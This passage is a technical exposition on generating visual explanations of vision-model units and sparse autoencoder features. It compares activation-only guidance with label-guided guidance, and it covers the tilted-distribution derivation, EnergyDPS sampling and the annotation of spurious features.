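# Evaluating generated visual explanations of neural network units: faithfulness to the mechanism versus alignment with task labels

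## Generated images and the two kinds of score

A vision model converts an image's pixels into many internal numbers, and then into an output such as a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the internal numbers represent. One of their older methods is to generate images that make one chosen number as large as possible. If striped fur appears in every image, the number probably has something to do with striped fur. This method, called feature visualization or activation maximization, dates from a 2009 technical report by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues.

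Whoever makes such an image can optimize it for the chosen number itself, for a label (so that the model's final layer classifies the picture as, say, an antelope), or for a mixture of the two. This choice changes both the picture and what a viewer can learn from it about the model.

### Units and sparse autoencoder features

A unit is any single number inside the network that someone wants to explain. The simplest kind is a neuron, one entry in the list of activations that a layer computes. A channel is the set of one filter's responses at all positions in the image, which researchers usually average or sum into one number.

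Neurons are hard to explain because many of them respond to unrelated objects. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed a neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation, known as the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

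A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a finished model. Its encoder takes the layer's activation vector v and computes a code z = ReLU(W_enc(v − b)), usually much longer than v, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the code, v̂ = W_dec z + b. In the simplest version, training minimises

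‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstructions. The right-hand term penalises codes with large or numerous nonzero entries, so most entries are zero for any given image. Many newer versions enforce this directly by keeping only the k largest entries. The SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) converts the 768 numbers that describe one image patch into a code with 8,192 entries. Each entry is an SAE feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept.

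There is decent evidence that the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) respond to more focused sets of images than the original neurons do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) scored units in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. In every layer they tried, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE was no wider than the layer, so the gain does not come only from having more units. In the model's last layer, again at equal width, about 90% of the SAE's features scored better than the original neurons. When 71 people compared pairs of image sets and picked the more focused one, their choices matched the score 79% of the time.

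Replacing raw channels with SAE features loses information. The SAE that Pach and colleagues chose recovered about 67% of the variance in the activations, so an image that explains one of its features explains part of an incomplete reconstruction of the layer. Most recent work uses SAEs despite this loss. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) makes the trade-off testable by applying the same visualization method to a raw channel and an SAE feature from the same layer.

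### How to generate an image for a unit

The obvious alternative to generating images is to search a photo collection for the pictures that activate the unit most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the early work, describes two drawbacks of this approach. The collection may lack the images that would reveal what the unit detects. And if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, it doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

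The first generation methods worked directly on pixels. They start from random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation, take a step in that direction and repeat, with the network's weights frozen throughout. Left alone, this gradient ascent produces high-frequency static that excites the unit and looks like nothing. So people subtract a penalty R(x), called a regulariser, and each step becomes

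x ← x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

where a is the unit's activation and the two ε are step sizes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who first did this for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, penalised the squared size of the pixel values. Later regularisers punished differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurred and jittered the image between steps.

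*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic-looking picture, and ran gradient ascent on the code instead of on the pixels. The generator can produce only certain kinds of picture, which rules out most of the static. The images had far better global structure, but those for any one unit tended to repeat the same composition. A follow-up, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), added a learned model of plausible codes and a little noise at each step. For a hidden neuron that earlier work had identified as a face detector, this method produced human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house.

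A third family of methods adjusts a text-to-image model's prompt, or the prompt's numerical embedding, until the generated images raise the unit's average activation. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, both from 2025, work this way. These methods are limited by what the text-to-image model can express in words, which matters more for a fine-grained texture feature than for a class with an English name.

Guided diffusion works without a prompt. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the unit's activation to guide this process. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, runs that estimate through the vision model to measure the unit's activation, and then nudges the half-finished image in the direction that raises the activation. The diffusion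 model needs no retraining, but the method is slower and needs more memory than the older optimisation methods.

All four families use an image prior, which keeps the generated images close to natural ones. These priors range from a weak pixel penalty to a strong diffusion model. Olah and colleagues noted in 2017 that strong learned priors give the most photographic results but make it hard to tell which parts of the image came from the model under study and which from the prior.

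### The two scores

Any of these generators will optimize whatever score it is given. Zhou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of score. The intrinsic score s(x) comes from the unit's activation on image x. The task-target score f_c(x) measures how well x fits some external target c. Their standard example is the log-likelihood of a class label, f_c(x) = log p(c|x).

For a classifier, one forward pass yields both. Suppose the unit is feature k of an SAE on a middle layer. Feed the image in, read the activation vector at each position of that layer, run the encoder, and take entry k. That gives one value per position, and some pooling rule, such as the maximum, reduces them to s(x). Then let the same pass run on to the final layer, which produces one raw number, or logit, l_j for each class j. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and its logarithm for class c is

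f_c(x) = l_c(x) − log Σ_j exp l_j(x)

The score s(x) does not depend on the layers after the middle one, whereas f_c(x) depends on the whole network, including the later layers, all the other units and every rival class. A change to an image can therefore alter f_c a great deal while leaving s the same. The target c also need not come from the model. Many vision models have no class outputs, including DINOv3, which Zhou and colleagues study. To get a task score, they use CLIP to rate how well the image matches a text prompt, which brings a second network into the explanation. They call adding such a score to a unit's objective "task injection".

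### When the unit is itself a class

The distinction looks weakest at the output layer, where the unit is the logit for a class and the label is the name of that same class. There s(x) = l_c(x), and f_c(x) equals s(x) minus a term that depends on all the logits together. That term does a lot of work. Take a toy classifier with three classes and made-up logits for four images:

| Image | Hartebeest logit | Impala logit | Bell pepper logit | Hartebeest probability | Hartebeest log-softmax |
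|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| D | 9 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.38 | −0.97 |

Between A and B the hartebeest logit does not move. The log-softmax climbs almost to its ceiling of zero purely because the impala logit fell. In C the hartebeest logit is lower than in B and the log-softmax is still slightly higher. The gradient shows why:

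∂f_c/∂x = (1 − p_c) ∂l_c/∂x − Σ_{j≠c} p_j ∂l_j/∂x

where p_j is the probability of class j. At image A the weight on raising the hartebeest logit is 0.27, and the weight on lowering the impala logit is also 0.27. So a generator that follows the log-softmax from there puts about as much into removing impala as into adding hartebeest.

Image D has the opposite problem. It has the highest hartebeest logit of the four, but the classifier labels it an impala. This happens in real networks. Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image that maximises the hartebeest logit is likely to excite the impala unit strongly too, since both animals are African antelopes. Nothing guarantees that the target unit will be the most active in its layer. They call a stimulus selective when it is, and recommend using the softmax or its logarithm to enforce this. The generator paper from 2016 reports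 that the training photographs that most activate the two units also look much alike, apart from the impala's longer horns and yellower coat. The unselective image therefore fairly represents what the hartebeest logit responds to, while a selective image shows what distinguishes hartebeest from the other classes.

Early researchers mostly used raw logits. Simonyan and colleagues chose them because the class probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall, and they found that optimising the probability gave less visually prominent images. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits but were less sure why, and suggested that the softmax may just be hard to optimise. The Plug & Play paper by Nguyen and colleagues supports that explanation. The gradient of the plain softmax has an extra factor p_c, which is close to zero for an image that does not yet resemble the class,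 so the search can stall at the start. The log-softmax gradient lacks that factor. The log-softmax is also the correct term for sampling images that are natural and belong to class c, because the target distribution is then proportional to p(x) p(c|x). The dispute over image quality was therefore partly about numerics, but the two scores still differ in meaning after the numerics are fixed.

The case for selectivity is weaker for hidden units than for output classes. The survey's formula allows a softmax across the units of any layer, but training only makes the output classes compete. A unit that detects stripes and a unit that detects hooves can both respond correctly to the same zebra, so an image that suppresses one to favour the other would misrepresent both. A hidden unit also has no class of its own, so someone has to choose the c in f_c(x), and that choice assumes something about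 what the unit is for.

### Four things a good image might be

People praise generated explanations for four qualities that are easy to confuse, though an image can have any one of them without the others. Faithfulness is how accurately the image reflects the unit's behavior. Realism is how closely the image resembles a natural photograph. Clarity is whether a person can say what the image shows and which part of it matters. Label alignment is whether the image looks like a given class, or whether a classifier assigns it to that class.

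In the survey's starkest example, gradient ascent without a regulariser produced a patch of coloured static for the "bell pepper" output unit of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The unit responds strongly to the static and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, yet no person would recognise one. Judged by the classifier's output, the image has excellent label alignment, but it has no realism or clarity. It shows something true about the unit, though it is a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

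A generated image can be faithful to a network because it reproduces the network's errors about the world. The same group trained a network on photographs with the colour channels swapped, to imitate a bug in the code that loads the images. The images they generated from its units showed recognisable objects in the wrong colours. A prior strong enough to correct the colours would have made the images more realistic but hidden the bug.

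In a third example, the researchers asked for images that would make a captioning model output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no bird, so they fail when judged by the label. They were still faithful to the captioner. When the researchers took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and edited the bird out, the model still reported a bird.

Even real photographs can leave a unit's meaning unclear. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two SAE features that respond to nearly the same images in the same places. One tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is, but a viewer can't tell them apart by looking at the photographs that activate them most. To distinguish the features, the researchers turn a feature up or down inside the model's representation of a real photograph,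 decode the edited representation into a generated image, and look at what changed.

Given the prompt "bell pepper", any text-to-image model can produce a realistic, clear image that matches the label but contains no information about CaffeNet or any of its units, because the model doesn't use CaffeNet to generate it. This is the most deceptive case, and it is easy to construct. Such label-only images make a good baseline, because an explanation of a unit should do better than a picture made from the class name alone.

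Zhou and colleagues say that interpretability is not the same as realism, but they still measure interpretability by closeness to natural images because people can read such images and the model they study learned from them. They acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the model but looks like nothing in nature. In their 2016 generator paper, Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was, which is a further reason not to use one quality as a measure of the other.

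### The question and four answers

Researchers disagree about which score should guide the generation of a unit's explanation and which should be used to judge the result. Zhou and colleagues favour using the unit's activation alone, and argue that adding a label score produces an explanation of the label instead. Others want to include the label score because people who ask about a classifier usually want to know how it recognises a class, and an image with no connection to any class may not help them.

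One view is that high activation is not enough, because an image can activate a unit very strongly and still misrepresent what the unit responds to on ordinary inputs. Another is that explanations should be judged instead by whether they help someone predict a unit's activation. The person sees the explanation and two new photographs, and tries to tell which photograph activates the unit more. Gu and colleagues test their edited images this way, with a language model as the judge.

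## The case for using the unit's activation alone

Zhou and colleagues argue that an explanation of a unit should show viewers what the unit responds to, and of the two scores, only the activation measures that. The label score also depends on the rest of the network, so adding it can fill an image with details that raise the label's probability without affecting the unit's activation. Viewers can't tell these details from the ones that excite the unit.

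Class labels also describe units only coarsely. Gu and colleagues point out that a change in the predicted category does not identify the visual property behind it. If turning a feature down makes a model stop predicting "song sparrow", the feature could concern the bird's beak, the streaks on its breast or the branch under its feet. They add that people find many features hard to describe. Work on language models also often uses activation alone as the score. *ADAPT* (2026), a method that searches for text that activates an SAE feature, uses the feature's activation as its only objective.

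### Three questions about any method

Zhou and colleagues sort explanation methods by three questions. Which object does the method study, meaning whose score does it use? What constraint does it place on that score? And how does it get images that satisfy the constraint? Their classification looks roughly like this:

| Family of methods | Object | Constraint | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
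| Activation maximization | A neuron, often with a class score | The single highest-scoring image | Optimisation with a regulariser |
| Dataset search | An SAE feature | Every image must pass a threshold | A photo collection |
| Prompt-guided generation | Usually a class score | A high average score | A text-to-image model with an optimised prompt |
| EnergyDPS, their own method | An SAE feature | A high average score | A diffusion model guided by the activation |

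The table describes typical use, which is slightly unfair to activation maximization, since researchers have often run it on a neuron without a class score. A method can combine any object with any constraint and any source of images. When Zhou and colleagues compare their method with others on DINOv3, all the generation methods optimise the same SAE feature's activation, so those comparisons test the constraint and the generator. Their case against label scores rests on a mathematical argument and a separate experiment, in which added guidance changed the pictures while the activation stayed about the same.

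### The closest distribution with a given mean activation

One image is a thin explanation, so Zhou and colleagues ask for a whole distribution of images, q(x). They want its images to activate the unit strongly, and they want it to stay close to p(x), the distribution of natural images. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x)/p(x)]

where E_q is an average over images from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. To get a feel for the scale, suppose q keeps a fraction P of natural images and discards the rest. That costs −log P nats, so 4.5 nats corresponds to keeping about one natural image in 90.

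The problem is then to minimise KL(q‖p) over all distributions with mean activation E_q[s(x)] of at least m. The solution is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

where Z(β) is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this an exponentially tilted distribution. The number β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the tilt.

The proof takes a few lines. For any candidate q, substituting the definition of q_β gives

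KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[s(x)] − log Z(β)

When β is set so that q_β has mean activation exactly m, KL(q_β‖p) equals βm − log Z(β). Any other candidate q has a mean of at least m, so KL(q‖p) exceeds this value by at least KL(q‖q_β), which is positive. Finding β is easy in principle, because the mean activation under q_β increases with β. If natural images already average m or more, β is zero and q is p.

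The best argument for using the activation alone is that the tilted distribution q_β changes how common images are only according to their activation. Of two images that are equally common in nature, the one whose activation is higher by one is e^β times as likely under q_β. Images with the same activation keep the proportions found in nature. So if dogs, fences or green backgrounds turn up in the explanation more often than in ordinary photographs, it is because they are associated with higher activation.

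Similar formulas appeared in earlier work. *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (2018) describes activation maximization as a search for local peaks of a Gibbs distribution, in which an image's probability grows exponentially with the neuron's response. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues had already treated image generation as sampling from a joint distribution of images and classes. Zhou and colleagues contribute the derivation from KL divergence and the argument about what belongs in the exponent.

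The derivation, however, works for any score, so it can't justify choosing s(x). If the label score f_c(x) replaces s(x), then by the same proof p(x) exp(ηf_c(x)) is the closest distribution to natural images with a given mean label score. The reason to use s(x) is that the question is about the unit. Measuring interpretability by KL divergence from natural images is also a premise, and a different measure would lead to a different distribution.

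### Why a mean and not a threshold

The obvious alternative is to keep only the images with activation above some cutoff t. Dataset search works roughly this way. Among distributions that satisfy the cutoff, the one closest to p is p restricted to the remaining images. Zhou and colleagues raise several objections to this approach, and a simple numerical example shows how serious they can be.

Suppose that activations of natural images follow a standard normal distribution and that the explanation should have a mean activation of 3. Tilting gives a distribution that diverges from that of natural images by 4.5 nats. Keeping only images above a cutoff requires a cutoff of about 2.69 and gives a divergence of about 5.65 nats. The restricted distribution is further from natural images in general, because the proof above shows that q_β is the closest distribution with the same mean activation.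 The images kept by the cutoff also cluster just above it. About 26% of them exceed it by less than 0.1, compared with about 6% of the tilted images above the same value.

Small changes to the cutoff also add or remove images. Zhou and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the old restricted distribution to one with a slightly higher cutoff is infinite. An infinite value doesn't necessarily mean a large change, because the divergence becomes infinite as soon as any image with positive probability is removed, even if the loss affects one image in a million. Their supplementary analysis is more informative because it uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the normal example at a mean of 3, the restricted distribution changes by about 3.3 per unit of mean activation for small steps, and the tilted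 one by 0.4.

They also ran a two-dimensional simulation, with four clusters of points standing in for natural images and a score between 0 and 8 that depends on a point's direction from the centre. Tilting stayed closer to the original distribution than a cutoff did, and its advantage grew as the target became more extreme. At a mean score of 7, the total variation distance from the original distribution was 0.62 with a cutoff and 0.51 with tilting. At a mean of 5, the distances were 0.20 and 0.15, and the crowding near the cutoff was almost the same.

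One DINOv3 feature shows why it is useful to examine images across a range of activations. Images with moderate activation contained green surfaces and white lines like a tennis court's, often with no visible ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the highest-scoring images would call this feature a tennis ball detector and miss its response to court-like surfaces and lines.

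A mean can also be misleading, especially for sparse features. If a feature is zero on 999 of every 1,000 natural images and 10 on the remaining one, then half the images in the tilted distribution with mean 5 activate the feature, and the other half are ordinary images unrelated to it. Real features can be about this sparse. For one DINOv3 feature, images from the unguided diffusion model had an average activation of 0.001, and guidance raised the average to 16. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem in their main comparisons by aiming for the activation of the four most activating ImageNet photographs, so the images they show do activate the feature.

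The same reasoning applies to methods that optimise a single image. *SALVE* (2025), for example, visualises an SAE feature by maximising its activation minus the usual pixel penalties. The resulting image is the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), where R is the combined penalty. A peak can be very unlike a typical sample. In the standard example, given by Zhou and colleagues, a standard normal distribution in d dimensions has its peak at the origin, yet nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about √d. The probability that a sample lies within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64), which is below 10⁻⁶⁰ for 1,000 dimensions. Natural images aren't normally distributed, so this figure doesn't apply to them, but an image at the peak can still be atypical.

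### What adding a label does

Now require a mean label score of at least r as well as a mean activation of at least m. The same kind of derivation gives

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x) + ηf_c(x))

where ∝ means "proportional to" and η ≥ 0 is the weight on the label. The value of β generally differs from its value without the label, because images that fit the label may already activate the unit.

Adding the label term breaks the property that made q_β attractive. Among images with equal activation, those that fit the label are now more likely than in nature, so the explanation can include many things the unit ignores. For example, if f_c is log p(c|x) and η is 1, the factor exp(f_c(x)) is p(c|x). By Bayes' rule, p(x)p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c), the distribution of natural images of class c according to the classifier. This amounts to replacing the distribution of all natural images with that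 of one class. If the class is "zebra", explanations will tend to contain a zebra, whatever the unit responds to.

Zhou and colleagues measure the change with a quantity they call task-injection distortion, δ. The activation-only distribution, q_β, has mean activation m, and δ is the smallest KL divergence between q_β and any distribution that has the same mean activation and a mean label score of at least r.

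If the images generated from the activation alone already have a mean label score of at least r, no change is needed and δ is zero. If their mean score is lower, δ is positive under the theorem's mild conditions. Requiring a label score is therefore either redundant or changes the explanation. It is easy to check which case applies by generating images from the activation alone and computing their label scores.

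The exact distortion is hard to compute for a real network, but Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound:

δ ≥ max over η ≥ 0 of { ηr − log E_{q_β}[exp(ηf_c(x))] }

The proof reuses the inequality from the earlier derivation, replacing p with q_β and the activation with the label score. The bound is zero when the label demand is redundant and positive otherwise. The true distortion can be much larger, because the bound doesn't include the requirement that mean activation stay at m.

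### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that over natural images the activation s and the label score f_c are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Here f_c is a rescaled score, because a log-likelihood can't exceed zero.

Without a label, reaching mean activation m means setting β = m, which shifts the activation's mean to m and pulls the mean label score up to ρm. If the required label score r is higher than that, the shortfall is r − ρm. Holding mean activation at m while making up the shortfall costs

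δ = (r − ρm)² / (2(1 − ρ²))

nats, and the lower bound is (r − ρm)² / 2. The factor 1 − ρ² is the variance left in the label score once the activation is known. The activation isn't allowed to help, so the whole shortfall has to come from this leftover part. With m = r = 3 the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Label score without injection | Distortion (nats) | Lower bound (nats) | Equivalent share of images kept |
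|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 90 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.125 | 0.72 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.045 | 4 in 5 |

The last column gives the distortion as the fraction of the activation-only images one would have to keep to move the distribution equally far. Adding the label changes the explanation as much as discarding 89 of every 90 images when the unit and the label are unrelated, but has little effect when their correlation is 0.9.

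Injection does little harm when the unit and the label nearly coincide. If f_c were an exact increasing linear function of s, adding it would be the same as raising β. Some output units come close to this, and a hidden feature that responds to one class and little else might too. Injection is more likely to do harm with a feature that responds to mesh texture wherever it occurs, since many classes contain mesh but most pictures of any one of them may not.

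Some label requirements cause large distortion even when the correlation is high. With ρ still at 0.9 and mean activation at 3, raising the required label score from 3 to 4 increases the distortion from 0.24 to about 4.4 nats, almost as high as for the unrelated label. The generator must then produce images that fit the label unusually well for their level of activation, and these are rare when the two scores are so highly correlated. If the activation may rise along with the label score, the distortion is only about 0.85 nats, which is the lower bound. People who use a label score therefore need to report both the activation and the label score, along with the label score before they added the requirement.

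### EnergyDPS step by step

Drawing images from q_β is much harder than writing it down. Zhou and colleagues draw them with the guided diffusion method described earlier, which they call energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling, or EnergyDPS. It modifies the algorithm from *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022), which reconstructs images from degraded measurements by steering towards agreement with those measurements. EnergyDPS uses the unit's activation in place of the measurements.

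The process starts with pure noise, x_N, and repeats these steps for i = N down to 1:

1. The diffusion model takes the noisy image x_i and computes u_i, the direction in which images at this noise level become more probable.
2. From this, the algorithm estimates the finished image: x̂₀ = (x_i + (1 − ᾱ_i)u_i) / √ᾱ_i, where ᾱ_i is the share of signal left at noise level i. This is Tweedie's formula, and it gives the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_i.
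3. The algorithm takes an ordinary denoising step, combining x_i, x̂₀ and a little fresh noise into x′_{i−1}.
4. It runs x̂₀ through the vision model and the SAE to get the activation s(x̂₀), computes how that activation changes with x_i, and adds the gradient: x_{i−1} = x′_{i−1} + ζ_iβ∇s(x̂₀), with ζ_i as the step size.

The estimate in step 2 is needed because the vision model learned from clean photographs and would give unreliable activations on noise. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues used the same kind of estimate for neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. They guided generation only by a network's prediction of a neuron's response to the image. Training that network on noisy images would have required showing noisy images to the animals. The generated images excited separately built models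 of the same neurons more than images from plain gradient ascent did, which suggests that they reflected the neurons more than the quirks of one predictive model.

The weak point of EnergyDPS is that it relies on a single estimate. An exact sampler would average exp(βs) over every clean image that could lie behind x_i. EnergyDPS computes the activation once, on the average of those images. Suppose a noisy image could equally well become a dog or a cat, and the unit responds only to dogs. The average image is a blur of both and may not activate the unit at all, although half of the possible outcomes would. Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with the exact correction produces q_β, and they describe EnergyDPS as an approximation to that sampler.

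The accuracy of the approximation is an open question. *Noise Conditional Variational Score Distillation* (2025) calls the errors of such single-estimate methods irreducible. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that the original algorithm is closer to searching for the most probable image than to sampling from the intended distribution. That would weaken Zhou and colleagues' case, because they criticise older methods for searching for a peak. Their own check against the theory is the two-dimensional simulation, where EnergyDPS stayed closer to the original distribution than retrieval or regularised optimisation at equal mean scores. But the regulariser in that comparison rewarded points for being higher up, regardless of where the clusters lie, so the optimisation method had little chance of doing well.

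More accurate samplers exist. Sequential Monte Carlo methods carry many candidate images along and reweight them, and *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) describes them as theoretically well founded. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trains a guidance network to predict the exact correction, which took 500,000 steps for 256-pixel images. Zhou and colleagues reject this approach because every feature and every β would need a new network. EnergyDPS needs no training, but it takes 96 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100 chip, so generating four images for each of 10,000 features would take one chip about 44 days.

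The error in the estimate means that the images only approximate the distribution in the proofs. This doesn't strengthen the case for label scores, because a label-guided version of EnergyDPS uses the same estimate and has the same error.

### From a feature map to one number

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a large convolutional version of DINOv3, at layer 20 of one of its middle stages. For each image, this layer produces 768 numbers at each of 16 × 16 positions. They trained a transcoder on a million ImageNet images until it explained 85% of the variance in the layer's activations. The transcoder here is an SAE whose encoder also takes input from neighbouring positions, and it keeps the 64 largest entries at each position. The diffusion model was also trained on ImageNet, at 256 × 256 pixels.

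A feature therefore has 256 activations per image, and EnergyDPS needs one. Zhou and colleagues combine the maximum and the mean:

s(x) = 0.3 × (largest activation) + 0.7 × (mean of the activations, with negative values set to zero)

The pooling formula was reportedly more stable than the maximum alone and reduced repetitive textures. It also makes the guidance favour large or repeated patterns. A feature with activation 10 at a single position scores about 3.0, while one with activation 10 everywhere scores 10. To reach a score of 16, roughly the level in the reported experiments, a pattern confined to one position would need an activation of about 53, while a pattern that covers the image needs only 16. A researcher who uses the unit's activation alone must therefore still choose how to define that activation.

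They also switch the guidance off at any step where the score exceeds a preset cap, so that a few extreme activations don't dominate. This has the same effect as replacing s(x) with the smaller of s(x) and the cap. As β grows, the target then approaches the distribution of natural images that score at least the cap, which is the hard threshold that Zhou and colleagues argue against. The cap is a sensible safeguard, but when guidance is strong it blurs the distinction between a mean and a cutoff, which much of their theory depends on.

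### Neurons compared with SAE features

If the unit's activation is the only guide, the result depends heavily on the choice of unit. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things will give a confusing set of images even with a perfect sampler. Zhou and colleagues ran a small pilot to see how much this matters. They used EnergyDPS to generate four images for each of 100 neurons and 100 SAE features, all chosen at random. GPT-5.4 then rated how clearly the four images in each set shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4.

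| Unit | Mean rating | Share rated above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| SAE features | 2.90 | 74% |

The gap of 46 percentage points is far too large to be sampling noise with 100 units in each group. Both groups used the same generator, so image realism can't easily explain the gap either. The pilot supports studying SAE features, consistent with evidence from CLIP that they respond to more focused sets of images.

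The rating measures clarity, however, and is weak evidence of faithfulness. If a neuron responds to both cats and car bodies, an accurate set of images should contain both, and GPT-5.4 should give it a low rating. A low score may therefore come from a faithful explanation of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Zhou and colleagues also had people rate the images from several generation methods, but those ratings also measure clarity. Even with SAE features, about a quarter of the sets showed no clear common concept.

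### Where the label belongs

Zhou and colleagues consider label-guided images appropriate for explaining how a model behaves in relation to a task. Their example is the search for spurious features of a target label, such as a background that a classifier associates with an object. For that purpose, the distribution with both terms in its exponent is the right target. The distortion δ then measures how far an explanation of the unit alone is from an explanation of the unit and the label together, and is no longer an error.

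Those who favor using the activation alone object to presenting a label-guided image as an explanation of the unit by itself. Anyone who publishes such an image should therefore state the label and the weight η, because changing either can produce a quite different picture for the same unit at the same activation.

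## The case for including the label

Many people study a unit because they want to know why a classifier puts images in a class. They may suspect, for example, that the classifier recognises cows by green pasture and will fail on a cow at the beach. Besides a picture of what activates the unit, they need to know which classes the unit helps to predict and whether those predictions should depend on it.

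The best argument for using a label score is that a unit can be a shortcut for one class and a legitimate feature for another. Sand is good evidence for "seashore" but poor evidence for "fiddler crab", and one sand-detecting unit may contribute to both, possibly with the same activation. An explanation meant to show whether the unit is a legitimate feature therefore has to involve the class. Researchers could include the class in the objective that generates the image, or leave it out and check the classifier's output afterwards.

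### Core and spurious features

Most of this work relies on annotations that Singla and Feizi (2021) collected in *Salient ImageNet*. They call a feature core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature for "band aid".

Their units are the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 classifier. The network had adversarial training, which makes it resist small, deliberate changes to its input and tends to make its neurons easier to interpret. In this layer it is easy to see how much a neuron matters to a class, because the logit for class i is a weighted sum of the activations r_j(x):

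l_i(x) = Σ_j w_ij r_j(x) + b_i

Singla and Feizi define the importance of neuron j for class i as the weight w_ij times the neuron's mean activation on training images that the network assigns to that class. They keep the five most important neurons per class. An earlier method chose neurons associated with the network's mistakes, so it misses any shortcut that gives the right answer on every training image.

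Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the five images assigned to the class that most activated the neuron, heatmaps of the regions that activated it, and "feature attacks", which are images altered to raise its activation. Five workers judged each pair of class and neuron. The feature counted as spurious if most of them chose the background or a separate object over the main object. For 232 classes, they judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the annotations to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and reported that 630 of the 5,000 pairs were spurious, including all five pairs in 15 classes.

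This procedure uses the label to choose both the neurons and the photographs. Workers saw only the images within a class that activated a neuron most, not the ones that activated it most overall. An annotation therefore describes what the neuron responds to in images of that class. This is already a label-guided explanation, made by searching a photo collection.

Singla and Feizi also used the annotations to test other networks. They added noise to the core or spurious regions of photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. For the class "drake", noise in the region of any spurious feature reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in the region of any core feature reduced it by less than 5%.

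### Images made for the label alone

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, wanted to replace the human judges with generated images. Their method optimises a prompt's embedding with fresh noise at every step, so the finished prompt yields many different images. Depending on the purpose, the score is one of these:

| Purpose | Score to maximise, on average over the noise |
|---|---|
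| Explain a class | log p(c\|x) |
| Explain a hidden unit | s(x) |
| Decide whether a unit is core or spurious for a class | log p(c\|x) + s(x) |

Some images made for a class alone leave out the object the class names. For "padlock", the robust ResNet-50 produced a pattern of wood with no padlock. For "dog sled", CaffeNet produced dogs, snow and trees but no sled, and for "bee" it produced flowers. The generator network that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 draws actual bees for the same CaffeNet output. Pennisi and colleagues argue that this hides the bias, because that generator can only reproduce the kinds of image it was trained on.

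These pictures are good evidence about the classifier. If it classifies an image with no padlock as "padlock", then a padlock isn't necessary for that output, and whatever the image contains is sufficient. One such image proves this without any theory of what the hidden units represent.

This point is narrow, though, because the classifier may also recognise padlocks on a plain background. The wood may matter less than some fine pattern in the picture, and the problem may rarely come up in real photographs. Counterfactual images can help to isolate the cause. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a counterfactual as an image altered in a minimal but meaningful way so that the classifier's decision changes. If replacing the wood with painted metal removes the "padlock" label, the wood was important to that decision. A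 single counterfactual can miss other features that the classifier uses, so the study recommends generating a diverse set for each image.

None of this identifies a unit responsible for the output. The class objective contains no hidden activation, so the same output could have come from many different combinations of units.

### Why add the two scores

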